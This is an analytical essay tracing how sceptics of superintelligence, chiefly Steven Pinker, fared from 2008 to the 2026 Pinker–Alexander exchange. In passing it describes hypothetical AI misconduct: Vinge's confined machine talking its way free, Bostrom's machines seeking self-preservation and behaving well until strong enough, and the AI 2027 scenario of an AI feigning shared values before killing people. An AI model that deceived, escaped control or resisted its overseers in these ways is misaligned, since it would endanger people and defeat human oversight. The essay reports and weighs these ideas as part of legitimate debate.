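# Scientists and intellectuals who dismissed superintelligence before 2015, and how their objections have aged

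## What was predicted, and what the sceptics denied

Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. By 2008 nobody had come close to building one, but a small literature already predicted its arrival, with dates. "The singularity" was the term for the time when smarter-than-human machines would change the world too fast for people to foresee. Over the next seven years the prediction reached magazines, professional societies and bestseller lists, and several prominent scientists and intellectuals publicly rejected it. They included the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker; Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*; the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, writing with the computer scientist Mark Greaves; and the Berkeley philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

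Four of these six critics rejected the singularity as a forecast but said little about risk, so it would be wrong to say they examined the danger of AI and dismissed it. The other two, Pinker and Searle, argued at some length that such machines would pose no threat, but they did so in the months after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a 2014 book mainly about that threat.

### The prediction, from Good to Bostrom

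Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Later writers kept returning to an argument made by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

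The definition alone does not show that better machines would lead to an explosion. If the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series fits into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). If instead each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that the design time stays at two years or grows, the machines still get better, but at a pace people might be able to follow. Good's premises allow both cases, and much of the later dispute is about which is right.

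Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong. He also thought that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was hopeful about the machine and wrote that human survival depended on building it early. It would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

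Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, thought Good had left out the disturbing part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had been promising something similar for thirty years, so he gave a date range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

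He saw four routes to it: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He used an analogy to explain how quickly change would follow. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. A machine that could run such trials even faster would open a gap like the one between people and other animals.

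Vinge distinguished a mind that only runs faster from one that thinks better, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. Even the faster kind worried him. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and inspecting their results. Vinge responded by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. Over years of his own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome.

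The essay also describes what failure would look like. If Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right about machine minds, or if a single neuron computes far more than most researchers assumed, there might never be a singularity. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, and performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Vinge deserves some credit for including this, because forecasters of this sort rarely say what would prove them wrong.

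The inventor Ray Kurzweil set out the best-known timetable in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based it on a "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade and the power of information technology about every year, so the twenty-first century would bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He predicted that supercomputers would have the raw capacity of a human brain by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020, and that software models of human intelligence would follow in the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing with it and with a person could not tell which was which. From then on, machines would redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles.

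Kurzweil predicted human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a person, for 2029 and the singularity for 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the arithmetic behind the second date. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world would by then spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year would add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. That matched his estimate of the capacity of all living human brains combined. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's production would come to 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

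AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity, when parity in the 2030s ought to be disruptive enough. The reconstruction also shows a larger gap, which is that the calculation covers hardware but not how fast software will come. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not sufficient. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scanning was doubling each year, and he predicted a detailed understanding of all the brain's regions within two decades. Allen and Greaves disputed this part of his timetable.

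A calculation by Geordie Rose of the computer company D-Wave shows how much software can matter. As the technology writer David Wood reports in *Anticipating the singularity* (2008), a 2007 supercomputer running a 1977 algorithm would need ten years to factor a 75-digit number, while a 1977 Apple II running a 2007 algorithm would need three years. A predicted date based on hardware alone could therefore be much too early or much too late.

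Kurzweil was far more optimistic than Vinge. He expected people to merge with their machines, so that the resulting intelligence would still be human, and he called the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian. He quoted Good's famous passage without the condition about docility, which Vinge had kept. One chapter of his book discusses protection from "unfriendly" AI, but a reader in 2008 who knew the singularity through Kurzweil knew it mainly as a promise of abundance and very long life. He also did not expect it to happen overnight. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) distinguishes a hard takeoff from a soft one, which takes years and has no agreed beginning or end, and lists Kurzweil's book under the soft kind. Kurzweil has kept both dates, and repeated them to Galeon and Reedy (2017) in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*.

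Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned the idea into a worked-out warning in *Superintelligence* (2014). He was cautious about dates. The expert surveys he cited gave a median estimate of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI, with a very wide spread around it, and his argument did not depend on the figure. On speed he replaced Good's leap with a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

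Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An intelligence explosion follows if the system's own contribution to that effort grows faster than the difficulty. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff, lasting hours to a few years, was more likely than one lasting decades, but he treated this as a judgment about two quantities nobody had measured.

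Bostrom's 2014 case for danger had two main parts. The first was that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine might pursue almost anything, including something worthless to people. The second, known as instrumental convergence, was that capable machines with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running and gaining resources. Together these claims imply that a machine could harm people without hatred, ambition or any other feeling, because they stood in the way of its aims. A weak machine with such goals might also behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them openly. This was a different argument from the one Kurzweil made in 2005, although newspapers often treated the two men as one school.

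### Four separate claims

The word "singularity" had by then come to cover at least four claims:

- Possibility: people can build machines smarter than themselves.
- Timing: such machines will come soon, within a few decades at most.
- Speed: once they exist, they will improve themselves at explosive speed.
- Danger: they would threaten people, perhaps all people.

Each of these claims can be true while others are false. Someone can conclude that an artificial brain is possible because the brain is a physical mechanism, and still expect it to take five hundred years to build. Machines could pass human ability in this decade and then improve at the ordinary pace of engineering. Superintelligence has to be possible to be dangerous, but it could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion, since a machine that took twenty years to become superhuman could still have goals that nobody wanted.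 Speed makes the danger worse, mainly because it leaves less time to notice and correct a mistake.

Different evidence also bears on each question. Trends in computing and AI performance bear on timing. Speed depends on what slows research and whether faster thinking would remove that obstacle. Danger depends on what goals a trained machine ends up with and whether people can control it. An essay that shows Kurzweil's curves to be naive addresses timing and perhaps speed, but not danger. Some academic writers separated these questions early on, though public debate usually kept them less distinct. In a journal's special issue on the philosopher David Chalmers's paper about the singularity, Awret notes that Chalmers first considered how likely a singularity was, and then how to handle one.

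### Opinion in 2008 and 2009

The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted a special report to the subject in June 2008. Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008) contains the report's essays and short answers from well-known technologists. Pinker rejected the idea most flatly. The magazine picked eminent people, so the answers show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

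Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize in 1980, thought the singularity might happen someday but doubted that it would come "in the next couple of centuries". He thought it could do harm, and said its effects would be enormous because the highest form of sentient beings on the planet would no longer be human. His disagreement with Kurzweil was almost entirely about timing. Hofstadter has since changed his mind, according to the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

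Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and then a company that modelled the human neocortex, held nearly the opposite position. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, and he expected some of those machines to be creative and self-aware. But he said that a singularity in which machines design machines in a runaway process would "never happen". His first reason was that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a better design is not enough to produce it. His second was that exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially, and so always runs into limits. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because everyone agrees that growth stops somewhere and the dispute is over how far above human ability it stops. The first reason, which resembles Kelly's later objection, is harder to answer.

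Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder whose law Kurzweil extended, called himself a sceptic. He did not expect a singularity, at least for a long time, and said, "I don't know why I feel that way." The nearest he came to a reason was that human evolution involved much more than intellect, such as the use of fingers, and he could not see machines closing that gap even if they became intellectually superior. His doubt carried some weight with engineers, but he offered little argument to examine. According to Wood, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, told a developers' conference two months later that the singularity might be only a few decades away.

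John Casti, who built computer simulations of complex human systems, considered the idea scientifically and philosophically sound and left open only the time frame. He expected people and machines to go their separate ways once humans were no longer the dominant species. Gordon Bell, a computer designer at Microsoft Research, said he basically supported the idea but had trouble seeing the particular transitions that would allow one exponential trend to follow another.

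In one of the longer essays, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted that people are machines and that engineers would eventually build artificial minds, though probably not before 2030. He expected the change to be gradual, "a period, not an event". He did not expect machines to take over, because people would stay a step ahead by building the same technology into their own heads and bodies.

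The others paid little attention to danger. Much of the report was about consciousness instead, and Glenn Zorpette's introduction called the conscious machine central to every version of the singularity. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but that machine need not be conscious. In the same issue, the science writer John Horgan mocked the singularity as a religious vision and spent much of his essay on how little neuroscientists knew about how a brain makes a conscious mind. That was a fair reply to people who hoped to upload themselves into computers, but it addressed Good's argument much less directly.

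The profession gave a more collective judgment a year later. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to deal with the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs said the likeness went no further, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI researchers openly called the pace of their own field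 somewhat disappointing.

This is the clearest evidence that the famous sceptics were close to the middle of expert opinion on speed and danger. Horvitz and Selman recorded the panel's scepticism but did not set out the argument behind it. The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. The panel worried more about near-term misuse, such as malware that learns about its victims.

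About five years after the panel, Selman reported in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machines had finally begun to see and hear. In the 2008 *Spectrum* report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi had still called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. The change came from deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on data instead of using hand-written rules. Selman noted that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He added that the field had not predicted the advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The episode shows that in 2009 the people best placed to judge the timing of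 AI failed to foresee an advance only about three years away, though it is not direct evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

### Where each sceptic stood

The table covers what the five parties argued up to early 2015. It draws on Pinker's 2008 survey answer and his later short essays on AI risk, Kelly's essay "Thinkism" (2008), Allen and Greaves's article "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), Dreyfus's paper "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012) and Searle's review of Bostrom's book (2014). "Left alone" means that the writer did not argue against the claim, and implies neither agreement nor disagreement.

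| | Possibility | Timing | Speed | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Granted in principle | Denied | Denied | Denied, after Bostrom's book |
| Kelly | Granted for the sake of argument | Doubted the dates, but rested little on them | Denied | Left alone |
| Allen and Greaves | Granted | Denied | Granted that it might happen one day; denied that it was near | Left alone |
| Dreyfus | Doubted; saw no reason to think that AI was possible | Denied | Dismissed with the rest of the singularity | Left alone |
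| Searle | Granted that computers can outperform people; denied that computation alone makes a mind | Left alone | Left alone | Denied, in reply to Bostrom |

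## Steven Pinker, from "never, ever" in 2008 to his open letter of 2026

In 2008, *IEEE Spectrum* asked a panel of prominent technologists when the singularity would occur, and Steven Pinker answered "Never, ever." Pinker, a psychologist of language, has long argued that the mind is a kind of computation, and he had not ruled out thinking machines on principle. Asked about machine consciousness, he replied that computers already had it in the sense of routing information, and that nobody would ever know whether they had first-person experience. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to last ten more years.

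Pinker explained in a few sentences why he saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He wrote that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. The futurists of his childhood had promised domed cities, underwater cities, commuting by jet pack, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, none of which had arrived. He added that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem by magic.

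The guess about Moore's law was good. By the late 2010s, chipmakers were taking noticeably longer to achieve each doubling. AI developers still got more computing power because they bought far more chips and used ones better suited to AI.

### What a list of failed forecasts can prove

Pinker's list works as an argument if its point is roughly that a vivid and popular description of the future is poor evidence that the future will look that way. Popular writers once described jet packs and domed cities as confidently as Kurzweil describes the singularity, and those things did not happen. This argument is sound, and it is a fair answer to anyone who believed in the singularity mainly because they had read exciting accounts of it.

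Pinker's list of failed forecasts does not justify "never". He would need to know how often such forecasts fail, and his list contains only failures. A child of the 1950s or 1960s also read about Moon landings, pocket telephones and video calls, which came true. If nine out of ten staples of futurism never arrive, the next one still has a one-in-ten chance, which is reason to think hard about an event as large as the singularity.

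The items on the list also failed for particular reasons. Test pilots flew jet packs in the 1960s, but the fuel lasted only seconds. The tallest building, the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, is 828 metres high, a little over half a mile, and no one has built twice as high largely because of cost and lack of need. Hardly anyone wanted a nuclear-powered car. A machine that could do skilled intellectual work cheaply would find buyers at once, so the history of jet packs is a weak guide to its prospects. And the list doesn't address Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which a critic can answer only by finding a fault in one of its steps.

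The remark about pixie dust has aged in a more mixed way. It is literally true, since a fast computer with no useful program does nothing useful. But deep learning needed a large increase in computing power before it worked well. Learning methods that could use the extra power then solved many problems for which nobody had written a solution. Better algorithms also contributed to the later progress.

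### Nordmann and the link from brain to computer

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argued more carefully against extrapolation in the same issue of the magazine. In his essay "Singular Simplicity" he objected that believers in the singularity extend a stretch of rapid progress without asking what produced it or what might stop it. One of his examples was the rate at which a brain can send signals to a computer, which researchers had raised from 2 to 40 bits a minute. Someone who assumes this growth is exponential can easily project another twentyfold rise to 800 bits a minute, then a third to 16,000, until direct communication between minds seems only a matter of time.

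The rate kept rising. In 2015 Xiaogang Chen and colleagues reported a speller that used scalp electrodes and reached 5.32 bits a second, or about 319 a minute, eight times Nordmann's higher figure. The user looks at one of forty characters on a screen, each flickering at its own frequency, and the electrodes pick up which frequency the visual part of the brain is following. One choice a second among forty characters carries log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, so the device was close to the limit of its design. It detected only where the user was looking, not private thoughts.

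Much faster communication required surgery. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford implanted electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease, and decoded her attempted speech at 62 words a minute. Nordmann was right on the point he was making, since progress came from switching methods, each with its own ceiling, and none of them passes thoughts from one mind to another. But anyone who had concluded from his essay that the rate would stay near 40 bits would have been badly wrong.

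### How certain "never" has to be

Pinker's answer has a further problem, which is how much a person would have to know in order to give it. The physicist Michael Nielsen worked this out in an essay that he wrote shortly before 2011. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's forecast into three events. A is the building of computers with at least human intelligence within a hundred years. B is those computers rapidly and repeatedly raising their own intelligence until they are far beyond people. C is a transformation of the world so great that it ends the human era, which is the singularity itself. Since C cannot happen without B, or B without A,

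p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(C|B) means the probability of C if B has happened.

Nielsen asked how low or high a reasonable person could put the three probabilities, given that nobody understood well how the brain works or what machine intelligence would require. He did not try to estimate them himself. He wrote that he would have a hard time taking seriously someone who put p(A) at 0.01, because that figure implies a deep insight into human thought and how it compares with computing, which he did not believe anyone had. He thought 0.99 just as overconfident, since an unknown obstacle might turn up or civilisation might suffer a major setback within the century. Multiplying his limits gives the following results.

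| Position | Human-level AI within 100 years | Rapid self-improvement, given that | Transformed world, given that | Probability of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Moderate, low end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate, high end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Most enthusiastic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Even the most stubborn sceptic Nielsen could call reasonable would put the chance at one in 500. To reach one in ten thousand with three equal factors, a person would have to put each below 5 per cent. Pinker's "never, ever" goes further still, because it covers all future time, while Nielsen's figures cover only one century. Nielsen also cited a 1960 experiment on overconfidence, in which people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

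His readers made some good objections. One reader asked whether the method would give a respectable probability to any claim about which people know little, such as a teacup in orbit. Nielsen answered with Bertrand Russell's teapot, placed in orbit around Saturn. Very few spacecraft have gone there, engineers built them to tight weight limits, and a teapot hidden on board would have shown up when the craft adjusted its course. A very low probability is fine for the teapot because people know so much about how it would have to get there, but nobody had comparable knowledge about machine intelligence.

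Another reader noticed that the result depends on how finely one divides the path. If the last step becomes two steps and each gets the range 0.2 to 0.9, their combined range is 0.04 to 0.81, and the sceptic's minimum falls from one in 500 to one in 2,500. Nielsen replied, correctly, that splitting a step cannot change its true probability. But the reader was right about Nielsen's limits, which he had assigned to each step by judgment. A determined sceptic could get well below 0.2 per cent by listing enough separate hurdles. The bounds are therefore rough, but they still show that Pinker's "never" was far stronger than his paragraph supported, and that a sceptic in 2008 could have said "probably not this century" without weakening the argument.

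### Intelligence without ambition

When Bostrom's book made danger the main topic in 2014, Pinker turned to a different and better argument. He had already used a version of it in *How the Mind Works* (1997), where he asked why Isaac Asimov's fictional robots needed a law against harming people when it would be simpler never to order them to do harm. He pointed out that aggression is difficult to engineer and does not appear in a machine by itself.

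He developed this argument in comments for the website *Edge* in late 2014 and in a short essay there in January 2015, "Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and argued that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. In people and other primates it comes from natural selection, which favoured individuals who competed for rank and mates, and this is why human history includes despots. An engineer who builds a problem-solving machine does not reproduce that selection. Pinker thought that people who feared a robot takeover were projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general, and he remarked that they never seemed to imagine an AI developing along female lines, able to solve any problem but with no urge to rule.

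The definition is good, and Bostrom could have accepted it, since his own case began with the claim that intelligence and goals vary independently. Pinker inferred from this that a clever machine would have no reason to hurt anyone, while Bostrom inferred that being clever would not guarantee that it was harmless. Neither inference establishes what goals a real machine will have. Pinker's argument removes one popular reason for fear, the idea that a machine will want power because powerful minds naturally do. But it doesn't address instrumental convergence, the part of Bostrom's case in which a machine seeks resources without any ambition.

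In 2015 Pinker also addressed the danger of badly chosen goals. He found it bizarre to suppose that engineers would build powerful systems without safeguards, when ordinary common sense had sufficed for table saws and cars. He also thought that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", and that people would introduce the technology in stages and correct mistakes as they went. This was a separate argument, and it assumed that progress would be slow and that the builders would be careful, both of which could be tested over time.

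In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker called it a fallacy to treat intelligence as an elixir that can solve any problem. He also mocked Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker objected that such a machine would have to be brilliant enough to rearrange matter and stupid enough to misread a simple instruction. This objection is hard to reconcile with his own definition of intelligence. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal it actually had.

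The book also claimed that fear of disaster can itself do harm. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a summary of Pinker's chapter, gives his two examples of imagined disasters that put people in danger, the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* warns of the psychological effects of a "drumbeat of doom". Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey shows that pessimism and withdrawal go together, but not which causes the other, and a warning can be true even if it has harmful effects. Some of the people most worried about AI have also responded by founding research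 institutes rather than withdrawing.

### Language models, 2022–23

Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, were the hardest test of Pinker's expectations. In June 2022 he took part in an email debate about whether simply making these models larger would bring them to human ability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published much of it in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Aaronson recalled that Pinker, Hofstadter, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of OpenAI's GPT-3, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

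Pinker thought the question of whether larger models would reach "general intelligence" was badly posed, because he did not think the phrase referred to anything. He knew that psychologists measure *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, but he compared it to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how a car moves. He found descriptions of artificial general intelligence either circular or mystical. Aaronson replied that he could imagine Einstein's mind running many times faster, and would be content to call that superintelligence.

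In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette* he was impressed that it could write plausible, well-organised prose without explicitly representing facts and goals, which many people would have thought necessary. But when he had asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, it had replied that the question did not specify. Readers in the discussion *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* were unconvinced. One of them had been switching between Indonesian and Spanish in conversation with a chatbot, which would have been unimaginable four years earlier, and thought Pinker's idea of what AI could do was quickly going out of date.

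The reader was right about the direction. Pinker had found real errors in the system he was using in 2023, but they were nearly worthless as evidence about later systems, because the next generation stopped making them. Marcus had complained in 2022 that the models could not add one trophy to two trophies on a table, and Alexander notes that GPT-4 did so easily. Pinker also said in 2023 that he doubted ChatGPT would "improve exponentially". This is harder to judge, because ability has no natural unit in which to measure a doubling. He could therefore defend the literal sentence, though he would have more trouble defending what most readers took from it.

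His view of the danger hardened in the same months. In remarks published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described the debate about AI as an existential threat as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and real AI. Its participants, he said, start from a couple of assumptions and add one doubtful step after another. His complaint about long chains of reasoning is fair in principle. As Nielsen's arithmetic shows, three steps at 80 per cent each leave barely an even chance that all three hold. How far this should lower an estimate of the risk depends on how doubtful each step is, and Pinker did not go through the steps.

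### The exchange of autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of calling people who worry about AI paranoid, and of promoting writers who attributed these people's fear to their being male or having unconventional lifestyles. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates reduce a complex question to two sides, reward one-liners and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He preferred bets on checkable predictions. He apologised for any offence and said he had never criticised Alexander personally, but he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser.

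Pinker begins his case in the letter by arguing that such scenarios are based on the idea of intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI and finally to an omniscient superintelligence. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also repeats his 2015 argument that stories like the paperclip maximiser depend on confusing intelligence with a wish to dominate.

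IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item based on an account by the technology site The Decoder, reports that Pinker also conceded in the letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race came from the group that had been warning about the danger. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and inadequately constrained AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by using software and other tools. He wants careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, legal accountability and human control, and he thinks talk of doom does not help with any of it.

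These admissions weaken his earlier position more than their tone suggests. In 2015 he expected people to fix mistakes because slow progress would give them time and because engineers are sensible. By 2026, on this account, he had given up much of both assumptions. His argument about motives survives, since it never depended on the speed of progress. But his position now rests nearly entirely on that argument, where it once rested on three, and a company that releases a system recklessly may give it harmful goals without giving it a desire to dominate anyone.

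Alexander answered with his own open letter. He agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth and said he had not proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and he wanted to read Pinker's sentences back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each one. His main evidence was Pinker's record. By his account, Pinker had doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI models would get much more intelligent, and had repeated the doubt in 2022 and 2023. Meanwhile, the models went from failing at two plus one to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

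Alexander was clearly right on this point. He said in 2022 that larger models would overcome the failures that Marcus and Pinker were pointing to, and they did. This matters because Pinker asked for checkable predictions, and Alexander's were checkable. It does not show that Alexander is equally reliable about extinction, since neither he nor anyone else has a record there.

Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), attacked that weak point on 23 November. It opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander wrote with other members of the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to share human values, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly all people with biological weapons once they are in its way. Pinker noted that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction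 by AI at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. He also noted that 2027, which the forecasters had called their single most likely year, was about six weeks away.

Pinker's remark about the year is unfair. The passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 can only be the date of an earlier stage in the story, and he mentions that the authors' median estimates were later. His point about probabilities is stronger. Robbins (2026) quotes his description of such figures as "moods with decimal points" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, and awards him the point. An estimate that moves between 20 and 33 per cent clearly does not come from a calculation, and nobody has a run of similar cases on which to base one.

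Pinker has the same difficulty, because calling a scenario preposterous is also a very confident claim about its probability. Someone who has no way to estimate the odds should not be sure that they are negligible. Nielsen's method is rough, but it helps somewhat here because it requires both sides to say which step they doubt and how much. On a podcast a few days later, Pinker discussed where such odds come from, according to the description of *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

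Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than the tone of their letters suggests. Robbins points out that both consider the technology dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants to ban it. Alexander goes further than Pinker in wanting an international agreement to slow AI down, as IT之家 reports. But Pinker's own list of real risks includes an AI agent that does serious harm because nobody constrained it. He denies that such harm could grow until it killed everyone. Whether it could depends heavily on how much more capable than people a machine could become.

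### Is intelligence one quantity?

This part of the dispute has the most evidence behind it. Pinker has held his position consistently. The writer Richard Hanania exchanged emails with him about it and, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, wondered whether people who had spent years defending *g* against poor objections had come to think of intelligence as a single scale on which one can place every animal and machine.

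*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from the newsletter Notes from the Circus, makes the technical version of the complaint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a clever high-school pupil, and extrapolated from there. Both claims require a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, as on a ruler. Nobody has shown that intelligence has such a scale. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of the word, and no two of them quite agreed.

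Alexander replied that his argument requires only that systems can be ranked by intelligence, which is possible even without a scale of equal steps. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and if later models improve in the same way, they will at some point be more intelligent than people. He grants that the curve will flatten eventually, but he sees no reason to expect it to flatten just below human level.

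Alexander supported the point with a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which "proves" that machines can never be larger than people. Its argument is that some people are tall and thin and others are short and fat, so size is not a single quantity and talk of a larger machine is confused. But a cruise ship is larger than a person in every dimension, so it does not matter how one weighs the dimensions. The weights do matter when a machine is better at some tasks and worse at others, and there Pinker's objection has some force. Alexander acknowledges that present systems are uneven in this way, but he expects them to surpass people even in their weakest subjects as they continue to improve.

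Alexander also pointed to evidence that abilities rise together. Researchers have found something like *g* in rats, birds and non-human primates. For AI, he cited Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who he said had found a single factor that explains about 80 per cent of the variance in an AI's scores on any benchmark. Their paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), compares dozens of publicly available models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. The first such average accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. The second and third mostly reflected mathematical reasoning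 and programming.

The figure is right, though Alexander's wording stretches it a little. The common factor explains 80 per cent of the variation across the whole set of tests, but a particular test may follow it more or less closely than that. The share is still remarkably high, since in people the first factor usually explains less than half of the variation in a set of mental tests.

Part of the difference comes from what was compared. The models ranged from small ones to others trained with vastly more computing power, and the larger ones tended to be better at everything. A researcher who gave school tests to children between the ages of four and eighteen would also find one dominant factor, and it would mostly be age. The result shows that the abilities of language models have risen together as developers scaled the models up, which is what Alexander needs to expect the next generation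 to be better in every area. It does not show that a single thing inside the model produces all these abilities, and Pinker's comparison with horsepower still holds. But a car with ten times the horsepower of another will generally be faster, even if the driver can't explain the engine. Alexander's crude single scale has predicted what the next model would be able to do better than Pinker's more sophisticated view has.

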